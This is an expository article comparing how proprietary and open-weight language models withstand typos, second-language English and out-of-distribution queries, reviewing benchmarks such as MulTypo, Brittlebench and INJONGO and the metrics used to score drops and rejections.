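# Robustness of language models to noisy and out-of-distribution inputs: proprietary versus open-source systems

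## Noisy inputs, out-of-distribution inputs, and how robustness is measured

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Its robustness is how well it keeps working when the input differs from the clean, expected questions developers usually test it on. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025), a survey, defines this more formally as the output f(x) staying stable or correct when the input x is disturbed or comes from a different distribution than the training data.

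An online shop might have an assistant that handles order tracking and returns. One customer writes, "Can I return the shoes I bought last week?" Another writes, "Can I retrun the shoes I bougth last wek?" A third asks, "Can I take an antibiotic for the blister from the shoes I bought last week?" The first two want the same answer, and a good assistant gives it to both. The third wants medical advice, which the shop never meant to offer, so the assistant should decline or refer the customer to someone else. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this case to explain why a service should check a request before the model answers it, because answering an unsupported request uses computation and may produce an unreliable reply.

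The mistyped query looks the most unusual if judged by spelling alone. The medical query is correct English and shares most of its words with the first query. A system that declined unusual-looking inputs would therefore wrongly reject the mistyped query instead of the medical one.

People disagree about which models handle both noisy and out-of-distribution inputs well. Some hold that proprietary systems do better on each, and others that ownership explains little of the difference between models of the same size and settings. A third claim is that further training for one language can improve one ability while weakening the other. The evidence for all three claims consists of scores, which depend heavily on what a study counts as noise or as out-of-distribution and on how it treats refusals.

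### Typing errors and deliberate attacks

Typographical noise means accidental typing errors that leave the intended meaning recoverable. These errors affect a model partly because it reads text in word fragments, which a typo breaks up. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts typing errors into four kinds. A person typing "return" may hit a neighbouring key (retyrn), press an extra one (returnm), miss one (retrn) or press two in the wrong order (retrun). The paper's program, MulTypo, inserts such errors into clean test questions using each language's keyboard layout. It is more likely to alter longer words and the middle or end of a word, and it swaps two letters only if different hands type them. It leaves numbers alone because changing one would change the question.

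The results depend on how the typos are generated. Zhao and colleagues gave maths word problems to Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, with seven typos for every ten words. The model scored 38.8 with MulTypo's errors and 12.0 with errors from a cruder program that ignored the keyboard layout. They tentatively attribute the difference to human-like typos already present in the training text. Human judges also found MulTypo's errors more natural. In English, they accepted an average of about 10 of 15 sentences from MulTypo and fewer than 5 of 15 from the cruder program. Studies that scramble characters at random therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary typos.

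Chinese writers typically enter a phonetic spelling and choose the character from a list, so they can produce a well-formed but wrong character without pressing a wrong key. These errors also count as noise, as long as the reader can still tell what the writer meant, but MulTypo does not cover them.

Whether an altered input is recoverable needs its own test. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which measures how far scores move when the wording changes but the task does not, accepts an alteration if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. A language model judged samples of every alteration, and three people also checked samples of the riskiest kinds, including typos. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. Some equally small edits would fail this test. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues,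 2025), a collection of minimal edits to test questions, changes "everyone loves dogs" to "evryone loves dogs" in one version and "no one loves dogs" in another. When an edit changes the right answer, a robust model should change its answer too.

Kumar and Mishra distinguish noisy input from adversarial input, which is text that someone has manipulated to make the model fail. Both can contain misspellings. A noise test draws errors at random, in roughly the proportions in which people make them, while an attack searches through many possible errors and keeps those that cause the model to fail. A model can handle the random errors well and still fail badly on the selected ones, so its score under attack is poor evidence of how it will handle users' ordinary typos.

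### What "out-of-distribution" can mean

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs from those in a model's training or intended use. The term is incomplete unless the writer specifies how the input differs, and researchers use it in at least three senses that call for different responses.

Sometimes the task is familiar and only the style or domain is unusual, so the model should still answer. In *DecodingTrust*, an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) took sentences that the models had to label as positive or negative and rewrote them as tweets, romantic poetry, Shakespearean lines or Bible verses. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.4% on the originals to 83.1% on the more freely rewritten Bible verses. Wang and colleagues also classed misspellings and extra spaces as "OOD style", and these lowered GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.6 points. That classification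 is defensible, since misspelled words are rarer in training text than correct ones, but it means that a result for "OOD robustness" may partly reflect how well a model handles misspellings. Kumar and Mishra add unfamiliar or mixed languages to the list of OOD inputs, which matters for models tuned to one language.

An out-of-scope query fits none of the tasks or categories that a system supports, so the system should decline it. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test for such queries, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 queries that fit one of 150 supported intents (an intent is something the user wants done, such as moving money between accounts) and 1,200 that fit none, such as "how are my sports teams doing". The unsupported queries resemble the supported ones in style and often in topic,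 because users who only partly know what a system does will ask it for plausible things. Whether a query is in scope depends on the service rather than the model. A question about blisters is out of scope for a shop assistant, even if its model could perhaps answer sensibly, but a health line running the same model might want it answered.

In the remaining sense, an input is out-of-distribution when it asks about something the model has not learned, most obviously an event after its training data ends. The model should then admit that it doesn't know. Wang and colleagues treated 855 news questions from 2020 as within the two models' knowledge and 263 from the first months of 2023 as beyond it. The models could infer some of the 2023 answers, so answering one of those questions was not always a mistake. A model with web search can also find answers that were not in its training data.

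Robustness in one sense does not imply robustness in another. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), an audit of a test set of scanned documents, therefore tests separately whether classifiers recognise a valid category when a document comes from a new source and whether they abstain when no category fits. Similarly, we cannot infer from a language model's success in reading Bible verses whether it would decline to answer the blister question.

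### What a test of a proprietary model measures

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's product or its application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send queries to the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call these models open-source, although the developer may keep the training data and code private.

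A downloaded model is a fixed file that a tester can run again next year, and the tester chooses what instructions go in with each query. An API may add filters on inputs or outputs, hidden instructions that the developer attaches to every query, and unannounced updates. If an assistant tested through an API declines the blister question, the refusal may come from the model, a filter or an instruction. The system may also correct the spelling before the query reaches the model, and an outsider can't tell whether it does. A test of an API therefore measures the whole system, which is useful to a buyer comparing products but misleading if someone credits the result to the model or to how its developer trained it.

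Where they can, researchers hold the model version constant. Wang and colleagues used the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI published on 1 and 14 March 2023. Romanou and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-5 from August 2025 and ran it with minimal internal reasoning, a setting many test pipelines use to save computation. They acknowledge that this gives only a lower bound on GPT-5's performance. A dated version identifies the model but not necessarily the filters around it.

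Limited access also means that researchers must partly guess which inputs are out-of-distribution. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the GPT models' training data to establish which styles were new to them, so they made artificial styles and picked recent dates instead. The same problem arises with open-weight models whose developers keep the training data private.

The rejection method in *SCOPE* uses a model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Researchers can apply it to a model with open weights, but not to one they can reach only through an ordinary API that returns finished text. If a comparison gives the open model such a detector and the proprietary model only its own replies, the results reflect that difference in setup as well as differences between the models.

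### Measuring the damage from noise

The usual measures start from two scores for the same model, one on clean questions and one on the altered versions:

- Absolute drop = clean score − score on altered input, in percentage points
- Relative drop = absolute drop ÷ clean score

Absolute and relative drops in accuracy can rank the same models differently. Suppose typos lower model A's accuracy from 90% to 84% and model B's from 60% to 55%. B looks more robust by absolute drop (5 points against 6), but A looks more robust by relative drop (6.7% of its clean score against 8.3%). The absolute drop gives the number of extra failures per hundred questions, which a business using the model would want to know. The relative drop gives the share of the original performance lost, and is the fairer measure when clean scores are far apart. Neither measure works well for a weak model on a multiple-choice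 test, because guessing keeps its score from falling very far.

The reversal also occurs in published results. Zhao and colleagues report relative drops for small, medium and large models at one typo per ten words, and the absolute drops can be calculated from their figures. The smallest Gemma model loses 9.9% of its score and the largest 3.7%, which they interpret as a sign that size helps. In absolute terms, the two lose almost the same amount, about 2.4 and 2.3 points. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the smallest and largest models both lose 5.7%, but this is about 1.7 points for the smallest and 2.9 for the largest. In both families, whether the larger model is more robust depends on whether one compares relative or absolute drops.

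The reported drop also depends on which alterations it covers. Romanou and colleagues group alterations by type and report the largest absolute drop within each group. For word-level changes, which include typos, deleted words and stray spaces, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 loses 6.5 points on average over six multiple-choice tests. Typos alone lower its score on MMLU, one of the six, by roughly 2%. Comparing the 6.5-point drop with another study's average drop from typos would make Claude look less robust than it is.

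Both kinds of drop are net figures, and improvements cancel losses. Say a model answers 100 questions, and after the typos five right answers turn wrong and three wrong ones turn right. Accuracy has fallen by 2 points, yet eight answers have changed. Otmakhova and colleagues count all eight:

- Unrobustness = answers whose correctness changes in either direction ÷ all answers × 100

They reason that a model which gets a question right only after someone misspells it was relying on the wording all along. *Brittlebench* has a related measure, which separates the variation in a model's right and wrong answers that comes from some questions being harder than others from the variation that comes from the model answering the same question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another.

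- Brittleness = variation within questions ÷ total variation

A model has a brittleness of zero if rewording a question never changes whether it answers correctly. A model may also give different answers to the same question with the same wording, and under both measures a single run cannot separate that randomness from the effect of the wording. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own measure.

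### Measuring rejection

OOD rejection means declining a query, abstaining, or labelling the query as unsupported, when it is out of distribution. It takes two rates to describe:

- OOD recall = OOD queries rejected ÷ all OOD queries
- False-rejection rate = in-scope queries rejected ÷ all in-scope queries

A model that rejects every input has perfect OOD recall but is useless, because its false-rejection rate is 100%. Other studies use the same two metrics under different names. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, measures an abstention rate on queries that call for abstention and an over-abstention rate on answerable ones.

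Not everyone reports both. Larson and colleagues preferred recall because a missed unsupported query gets a completely wrong response, whereas a customer wrongly turned away sees a fallback message and can try again. That preference is reasonable as long as customers don't have to try again too often. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models abstain on unanswerable questions, also concentrates on recall, after finding that precision (the share of a model's rejections that are correct) was generally high.

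Precision is an unreliable substitute for the false-rejection rate because it depends on the mix of queries. For example, a system that rejects 45 of 900 in-scope queries and 80 of 100 out-of-scope queries has an OOD recall of 80%, a false-rejection rate of 5% and a precision of 64% (80 of 125 rejections). If the same 900 in-scope queries came with only 10 out-of-scope ones, and the system rejected 8 of those, its recall and false-rejection rate would not change, but its precision would fall to 15% (8 of 53 rejections).

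Studies also define abstention recall differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, includes wrong answers to answerable questions as missed abstentions, on the view that a model should abstain when it is about to be wrong. If the imaginary system gets 90 of its 855 in-scope answers wrong, its recall on that formula is 80 ÷ (80 + 20 + 90), or 42%, compared with 80% when those wrong answers are left out.

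Refusals can also be hard to recognise. A reply such as "I can't be sure, but a mild antibiotic might help" both declines and answers, which Wen and colleagues call partial abstention. Some researchers search replies for set phrases, while others, as in *AbstentionBench*, have a second language model give a yes-or-no judgement on each reply. A looser standard for what counts as declining raises both OOD recall and false rejection.

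*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains why combining answers and refusals into one score doesn't give a fair comparison. An abstention is neither correct nor incorrect, so the score has to assign it some value, and the ranking can then reflect that value more than the quality of the decisions. Measuring accuracy only on answered questions avoids this choice but leaves out coverage, the share of questions answered. For example, a model that answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 45 right has an accuracy of 90%, while a model that answers all 100 and gets 70 right has an accuracy of 70%, even though it gives 25 more correct answers.

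Many detectors do not give a yes or a no at all. They give each query an OOD score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system rejects. Lowering the threshold catches more unsupported queries and turns away more valid ones. The AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarises the detector across all thresholds:

- AUROC = probability that a random OOD query gets a higher OOD score than a random in-scope query, with ties counted as half

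An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If three OOD queries score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two in-scope queries score 0.5 and 0.2, the OOD query scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Calculating it requires graded scores. A proprietary system that only answers or declines gives a single pair of rates, unless the tester builds a score another way, such as by asking the same question several times and measuring how much the replies disagree.

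A detector with a good AUROC can still reject too many valid queries to be usable in a service. Li and colleagues therefore also report the share of valid queries that a detector rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD queries. In one of their tests on CLINC150 queries, a simple detector based on the model's output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.91 but rejected 41% of valid queries at that threshold.

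Their own method sets the threshold using only a sample of in-scope queries, so that, say, 5% of them score above it. With M queries in the sample, the chance of falsely rejecting a future valid query is at most 5% plus 1/(M + 1). The guarantee holds only if future valid queries resemble the sample. If the shop calibrates on neatly typed questions and its customers misspell theirs, the bound no longer applies, and the detector may start to reject valid requests to return shoes.

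## The case that proprietary systems are more robust

The argument for proprietary systems is that their developers tend to have larger models, training text in more languages, feedback from users, and extra processing around the model.

Size and data matter because a typo turns a familiar word into an unusual sequence of tokens. Training on more text exposes a model to more of these sequences, and a larger model has more capacity to learn that "retrun" and "return" appear in the same kinds of sentences. Language coverage matters because a model has to infer a misspelled word from the words around it, which it can't do in a Swahili sentence if it has had very little training in Swahili.

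Companies that run a popular chat service also see what people really type. OpenAI's ChatGPT attracted over 100 million users in two months, according to *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023). When a user misspells a question, gets a useless answer and asks again, OpenAI has an example it could train on. A developer that only releases weights for download never sees such exchanges. A company running its own service can also correct spelling or check a query before the model answers. Anyone who deploys an open-weight model can add these steps, but they have to build them.

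Wang and colleagues sketch a theoretical reason to expect large models to cope with unfamiliar input. They borrow a result from learning theory about a classifier trained on one kind of data and tested on another:

- Error on new data ≤ error on familiar data + distance between the two kinds of data + lowest combined error that one classifier could reach on both + a term that shrinks as the training sample grows

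A very large training set makes the last term small. If the set is also varied, fewer inputs lie far from it, so the distance shrinks too. Wang and colleagues warn that this analysis is not rigorous for models like ChatGPT. The inequality also doesn't depend on who holds the weights, so it favors proprietary systems only if their developers have more or better data, which outsiders can rarely check.

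Supporters also expect these advantages to help a system decline unsupported queries, which researchers have to test separately.

### Early tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4

In February 2023, Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT with two older OpenAI models and seven models that anyone could download, and ChatGPT made the fewest errors on all six sets of adversarial text. Five of these sets came from the AdvGLUE collection, in which researchers had altered sentences with typos, distracting additions and rewriting to mislead earlier models. In the sixth, ANLI, people had written examples to fool a model. ChatGPT's error rates were between 18% and 55%. Its lead over the best downloadable model ranged from 23.4 points on judging whether one text follows from another to 0.6 points on judging the sentiment of film reviews. Wang and colleagues kept most of their test sets small because OpenAI did not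 yet offer an API for ChatGPT, and the 0.6-point lead on film reviews amounts to one sentence in 148.

These figures are weaker evidence of robustness than they look. Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of correct answers that an attack turns into wrong ones, but the published percentages match plain error rates on the altered text. For example, ChatGPT's 18.0% on one set is 14 errors in 78 questions. A model that could not do the task even on clean text would therefore look fragile. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, have identical error rates on all six sets, mostly no better than guessing. Both probably gave the same default answer regardless of the sentence. If so, ChatGPT's lead over them is evidence that it could follow the instruction, not that typos hurt its accuracy less. Flan-T5, the downloadable model that came within one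 sentence of ChatGPT on film reviews, had been trained to follow instructions.

To test out-of-distribution input, Wang and colleagues chose two datasets from 2022, after ChatGPT's training text reportedly ended. They used 331 reviews from the online shop Flipkart and 100 synthetic patients, whose illnesses the model had to pick from a list of about fifty. They scored both with F1, which combines precision and recall. On the reviews, ChatGPT tied at 60.6 with DeBERTa-L, a downloadable model with only 435 million parameters. On the patients, it scored 20.2, which is still poor but well above the best downloadable model (12.3). OpenAI's older models scored 18.9 and 19.6. Wang and colleagues doubt that these data were really out-of-distribution, because product reviews and medical diagnosis are common subjects online.

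*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) offers a clearer comparison, testing each model on clean and altered versions of the same questions. A program finds the words that most influence a model's output and tries typos in them: a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space. It keeps the version that makes the model most likely to reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question", then repeats the process on that version, making up to eight edits in total. The program needs a model's weights, so Gan and colleagues could not run it on OpenAI's models. They selected the typos using Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and gave the same altered questions to the other models.

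The table gives the drops in percentage points, averaged over versions with one, two, four and eight edits. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, BBH of varied reasoning tasks, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Model | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (proprietary) | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| ChatGPT (proprietary) | 8.5 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Mixtral-8×7B (open-weight) | 8.3 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
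| Vicuna-33B (open-weight) | 9.0 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Vicuna-13B (open-weight) | 5.0 | 8.7 | 5.2 |

GPT-4 did best, but being proprietary doesn't explain this on its own. ChatGPT is also proprietary, and it lost slightly more points than the open-weight Mixtral on all three tests. ChatGPT did no better in relative terms on GSM8K, where both models lost about 12% of their clean score.

Gan and colleagues credit GPT-4 with human-level comprehension, but 100 questions per test is a small sample for such a strong claim, and a drop of 2.3 points is only about two questions. The design may also favour GPT-4, because Mixtral comes from the same company as Mistral-7B and could share more of its weaknesses. The typos were also selected rather than random. Four random typos lowered Vicuna-33B's score by only 0.6 points on average, compared with 9.7 for four selected ones.

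One solid argument for proprietary systems is that withholding a model's weights prevents attackers from using them to select typos against it. When Gan and colleagues used Mistral-7B's weights this way, with eight edits per question, its GSM8K score fell from 43.7% to 19.2%. The same typos lowered Mixtral's score less, from 68.5% to 53.4%.

### GPT-5.2 and three open-weight models

Many people write to language models in English as a second language and also make typos. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested the two together on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B.

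They tested each model on six benchmarks in four versions: standard English, second-language English, standard English with typos, and second-language English with typos. A program called Trans-EnV produced the second-language versions by rewriting each question in a beginner's simple grammar, with features typical of people whose first language is Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Mandarin, Portuguese, Russian or Spanish. MulTypo, Zhao and colleagues' keyboard-based program, then added typos at rates of one, four and seven for every ten words.

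MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag (a test of commonsense inference) have fixed answers. The other benchmarks call for open-ended replies. IFEval uses a set of rules to check whether the reply follows the instructions in the question. GPT-4o scores the quality of each reply in MT-Bench, which consists of conversations, and chooses between the reply and a reference answer in AlpacaFarm.

The table shows the effect of typos alone at the highest rate. The first three rows are percentages, and the last is the judge's average score.

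| Test | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.7 → 80.8 | 83.6 → 77.3 | 69.2 → 62.6 | 69.2 → 50.1 |
| IFEval | 78.4 → 52.9 | 74.7 → 55.5 | 56.7 → 43.4 | 56.0 → 37.7 |
| AlpacaFarm | 92.2 → 91.4 | 79.2 → 71.1 | 44.7 → 39.4 | 67.9 → 56.4 |
| MT-Bench | 4.40 → 4.18 | 4.11 → 3.87 | 3.66 → 3.14 | 3.54 → 3.07 |

GPT-5.2 had the smallest drop on MMLU, AlpacaFarm and, by a narrow margin, MT-Bench. On MMLU it lost 4.9 points, compared with 6.3 for DeepSeek, 6.6 for Qwen and 19.1 for Llama. On GSM8K the strongest models lost 5 to 7 points and the weaker ones 18 to 19, while on HellaSwag all four lost about 3.

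The exception is IFEval, where GPT-5.2 lost 25.5 points, more than any of the other models and about a third of its clean score. DeepSeek and Qwen lost about a quarter of theirs. Some of these losses may come from the scoring rather than from misunderstanding. IFEval instructions sometimes ask for a particular word, and if a typo changes that word and the model copies the typo, the scoring rules count the reply as wrong.

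Seven typos in ten words is also far more than most people make. At one in ten, GPT-5.2 lost 0.8 points on MMLU and Qwen lost 0.6, so Qwen, a small open-weight model, held up as well as the proprietary one. DeepSeek lost 2.0 points and Llama 10.5. Llama's figure is odd, because the model lost only about one point when Liu and colleagues added the same light typos to second-language questions. Its clean score may be too high, which would inflate all its drops. Comparing the lightest typo rate with the heaviest avoids using the clean score. By that measure, GPT-5.2 lost 4.1 points, DeepSeek 4.3, Qwen 6.0 and Llama 8.6.

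DeepSeek's place in that list is hard to explain by ownership. Liu and colleagues used it through an API, and at one point they contrast "API models" with open-weight ones, but DeepSeek is open-weight in the same sense as Qwen and Llama. On most of these tests, it nevertheless behaves more like GPT-5.2. It is also much larger than the other two open-weight models, with hundreds of billions of parameters against 7 and 8 billion. Liu and colleagues chose small models because the largest open-weight ones would have cost roughly ten times as much to run and their question was how the two kinds of variation combine. Llama 3 is also older, released in April 2024, well over a year before GPT-5.2. The study is decent evidence that GPT-5.2 withstands heavy typos better than small, older open-weight models on most tasks, but it can't separate the effect of ownership from those of size and age.

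To find out whether the combined damage exceeds the sum of its parts, Liu and colleagues calculate an interaction:

- Interaction = (drop from second-language English + drop from typos) − drop from both together

The value is positive when the two kinds of damage overlap, making their combined effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when each makes the other worse.

On the tests with fixed answers, the combined drop from typos and second-language English was usually no larger than the sum of the separate drops. Second-language English alone lowered GPT-5.2's MMLU score by about 15 points, three times as much as the heaviest typos did. The interaction, meaning how far the combined drop fell below the sum, averaged 0.4 points on MMLU for Qwen, 1.3 for DeepSeek and 11.2 for Llama, although a clean score that is too high would inflate Llama's figure here too. Liu and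 colleagues also report an interaction of 10.8 points for GPT-5.2, but their published scores give a figure of almost exactly zero. On GSM8K the interaction averaged close to zero, and on HellaSwag it was slightly positive for every model.

The combined loss was less predictable for free-form replies. On MT-Bench it exceeded the sum of the separate losses for GPT-5.2 (an interaction of −0.21 on the judge's scale) and DeepSeek (−0.15), roughly equalled it for Llama, and fell short of it for Qwen (+0.12). On AlpacaFarm it exceeded the sum for all four models, by the most for GPT-5.2, at 5.1 points. On IFEval, GPT-5.2 lost 8.4 points less than the sum, while DeepSeek lost 6.3 points more. The models ran at a setting that leaves some randomness in their replies, so the smallest of these differences mean little. The larger ones matter for the proprietary case because, in conversation, GPT-5.2's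 small losses from typos alone understate its losses when a second-language writer mistypes.

### Languages with little training text

Proprietary models have had their widest leads in languages with little text online. *INJONGO* (Yu, Alabi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell what a user wants in 16 African languages and English. Native speakers read English requests from the dataset behind CLINC150 and wrote their own with the same intent. For example, a request to send ten dollars from Bank of America to Capital One became, in Xhosa, a request to move 200 rand between the South African banks FNB and Absa. The models had to sort these requests into 40 intents without seeing any worked examples.

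Averaged over the African languages, GPT-4o got 65.1% right and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 59.1%. The best open model, Aya-101, got 42.4%, so GPT-4o led by 22.7 points and Gemini by 16.7. Yu and colleagues report that both led by more than 20 points, but they compare them with Llama 3.3 70B, which they name as the best open model even though it got only 38.5% in their results. In English, Gemini (81.8%), Llama (81.1%) and GPT-4o (80.9%) scored nearly the same.

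The gap varied widely by language. In Swahili, which has a great deal of text online, Llama 3.3 scored 80.6% and GPT-4o 84.5%. In Oromo they scored 12.4% and 59.3% respectively, and in Ewe even GPT-4o scored only 15.1%. Yu and colleagues think the amount of available text explains much of this variation, and these scores are consistent with that. Part of the gap also came from unfamiliarity with the task. Five worked examples raised Gemini's score by 14.3 points and that of Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model also from Google, by 21.8, which narrowed the gap between them from 26 points to under 19.

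Nobody added typos to these requests, so these are all clean scores. Kumar and Mishra count an unfamiliar language as one kind of out-of-distribution input, and the proprietary models handled it much better. This supports the claim about language coverage but doesn't show that typos would lower those models' scores less. Suppose typos lowered one model's score from 65% to 55% and another's from 40% to 36%. The first would still be the better choice for a service, but it would have lost more in both absolute and relative terms.

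A gap in clean scores can also come from comparing models of very different sizes. In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025) compared Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial system, with Llama 3.2 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model they describe as lightweight. Gemini scored about 24 points higher at judging how one sentence relates to another in six languages.

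Later scores suggest that the gap in African languages has narrowed. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compiles results from AfroBench-Lite, which uses the INJONGO requests in 14 of the 16 languages. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 84.4% right, Gemini 2.0 Flash 82.5% and Meta's open-weight Llama 4 73.9%. In English, Llama 4 was slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 (88.9% against 87.8%). On the same 14 languages, the 2025 results work out at about 69% for GPT-4o and 46% for Aya-101, so the lead of the best proprietary model shrank from about 24 points to about 10. The comparison is rough because the two tests were not set up identically. Gemma 2 27B scored about 36% in one and 31% in the other. Size still matters a lot among the open-weight models, and the much smaller Gemma 3 27B got only 55.2%.

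The gap looks wider in the average over all seven AfroBench-Lite tasks, where GPT-4.1 scored 67.0 and Llama 4 scored 49.7. But Llama 4 scored 11.2% in English on a four-option multiple-choice exam, where guessing would give 25%. A problem with the format of its answers probably caused that low score, so the intent scores are the fairer comparison.

Azime and colleagues suggest that proprietary developers may have more or better training data, but say the reason for the gap is not entirely clear. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, agree that open models trail most in African languages. When they trained Gemma 3 4B further on about 22 billion tokens (word fragments) of mostly African-language text, its translation score rose from 36.0 to 62.7. Other developers can therefore make up at least some of a proprietary developer's lead in language coverage, where enough text exists to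 train on.

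## The case that ownership explains little

Keeping a model's weights private limits what outsiders can do with it but doesn't change how the model processes a typo such as "retrun". Developers train proprietary and open-weight models in much the same way, on very large amounts of text split into word fragments. Those who doubt that ownership matters therefore expect the same typos to hurt both kinds of model, and any difference between them to come from size, age or training.

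Some results already described fit this view. ChatGPT lost slightly more points to selected typos than the open-weight Mixtral did, and DeepSeek-V3.2 behaved more like GPT-5.2 than like the small open models tested alongside it. If ownership explains little, the damage from noise should vary as much within each group of models as between the two groups. *Brittlebench* is a good test of this because it applies the same alterations to two commercial models and six open-weight ones.

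### Fifteen ways to alter a question

Romanou and colleagues started from six multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA (graduate-level science). They altered the questions in fifteen ways, which fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes: typos, missing function words such as "of", spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words and split words.
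- Padding: quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the beginning and end of the prompt.
- Augmentation: a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional appeal, or an added paraphrase that explains the question.
- Paraphrasing: a rewrite by GPT-4o that changes the vocabulary, the syntax, or anything it likes.

The programs add a lot of noise. The typo program gives every word a 50% chance of an error. Another program inserts up to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten, so its output looks more like a badly converted PDF than something a person would type. The padding program adds five extra characters at each end.

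That much damage might have made some questions unanswerable, so the check on meaning matters. For each of the six tests and each of the four riskiest alterations (typos, missing function words, merged words and split words), the three human judges compared 35 original questions with their altered versions. GPT-5, which judged 2,400 pairs, agreed with them 94% of the time. It found that only five pairs failed the check. In those pairs, the alteration had damaged a phrase such as "greater than" or removed a small word that related two quantities.

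Five failures in 2,400 can't account for losses of several points. The check is a little lenient, though, because the judges saw the original beside the altered version. This made garbled words much easier for them to decode than for a model given only the altered version.

### Separating hard questions from fragile answers

To calculate brittleness, Romanou and colleagues give each question to a model in every wording and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With Y for the score, D for the question and P for the wording, the total variance splits into two parts:

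- Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first part measures how much questions differ in their average score, taken over all wordings of each question. It is large when some questions are reliably easy and others reliably hard. The second part measures how much a question's score varies with its wording, averaged over all questions. Brittleness is the second part divided by the total.

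Two questions in two wordings are enough to show the calculation:

| | Clean | With typos | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The four scores have a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.1875. The question averages, 1 and 0.5, have a variance of 0.0625, which is the part due to difficulty. The remaining 0.125 is the average variance within the questions. Brittleness is 0.125 ÷ 0.1875, or 67%.

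If typos instead turned A from right to wrong and B from wrong to right, the drop would be zero but brittleness would be 100%, because each question would average 0.5.

By this measure the commercial models do better. Wording accounts for about half of the variance in most open models and a little over a quarter in the commercial ones. The real difference may be larger, because any randomness in API replies counts as brittleness here.

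But the brittleness measure combines all fifteen alterations, and the open models are much weaker on one group of them. Brittleness also rises when a model is guessing, since a guess can easily change with the wording, so weak models tend to look brittle whether they are proprietary or open.

### The eight models compared

The table shows the worst-case drops that Romanou and colleagues report for word-level changes and padding, in percentage points and averaged over the six tests. It also shows the drop from typos alone and the relative drop for the worst word-level change. The prompts included no worked examples.

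| Model | Clean score | Worst word-level drop | Relative drop | Typos alone | Worst padding drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 8.3% | 4.28 | 1.87 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.32 | 12.6% | 9.32 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.54 | 9.2% | 7.54 | 5.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.50 | 10.8% | 8.50 | 16.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.27 | 12.2% | 9.27 | 7.17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.49 | 11.3% | 7.49 | 6.65 |
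| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.08 | 10.9% | 7.08 | 10.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.42 | 21.7% | 9.32 | 21.61 |

The worst word-level drop averages 7.9 points for the two commercial models and 8.2 for the six open ones. That 0.3-point difference is much smaller than the 2.8-point gap between Claude and GPT-5. It also reverses if one averages all six word-level alterations instead of taking the worst. The commercial models then lose 4.4 points and the open ones 3.7.

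The results for typos alone are less clear. Commercial models did better on average, at 6.8 points against 8.2 for open models, but this is because Claude did better than every other model, while GPT-5 tied for last. Claude's worst word-level result came from the runs of spaces, which matter less for mistyped questions. The typo results are therefore a reason to choose Claude, but not to prefer proprietary models in general.

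Padding gives a different result. The worst drop averages 1.3 points for the commercial models and 11.3 for the open ones, and both commercial models lose less than any open one. If ownership were irrelevant, the two commercial models would be the best two of eight by chance one time in 28. Those odds somewhat overstate the evidence, because the six open models come from two developers and aren't independent.

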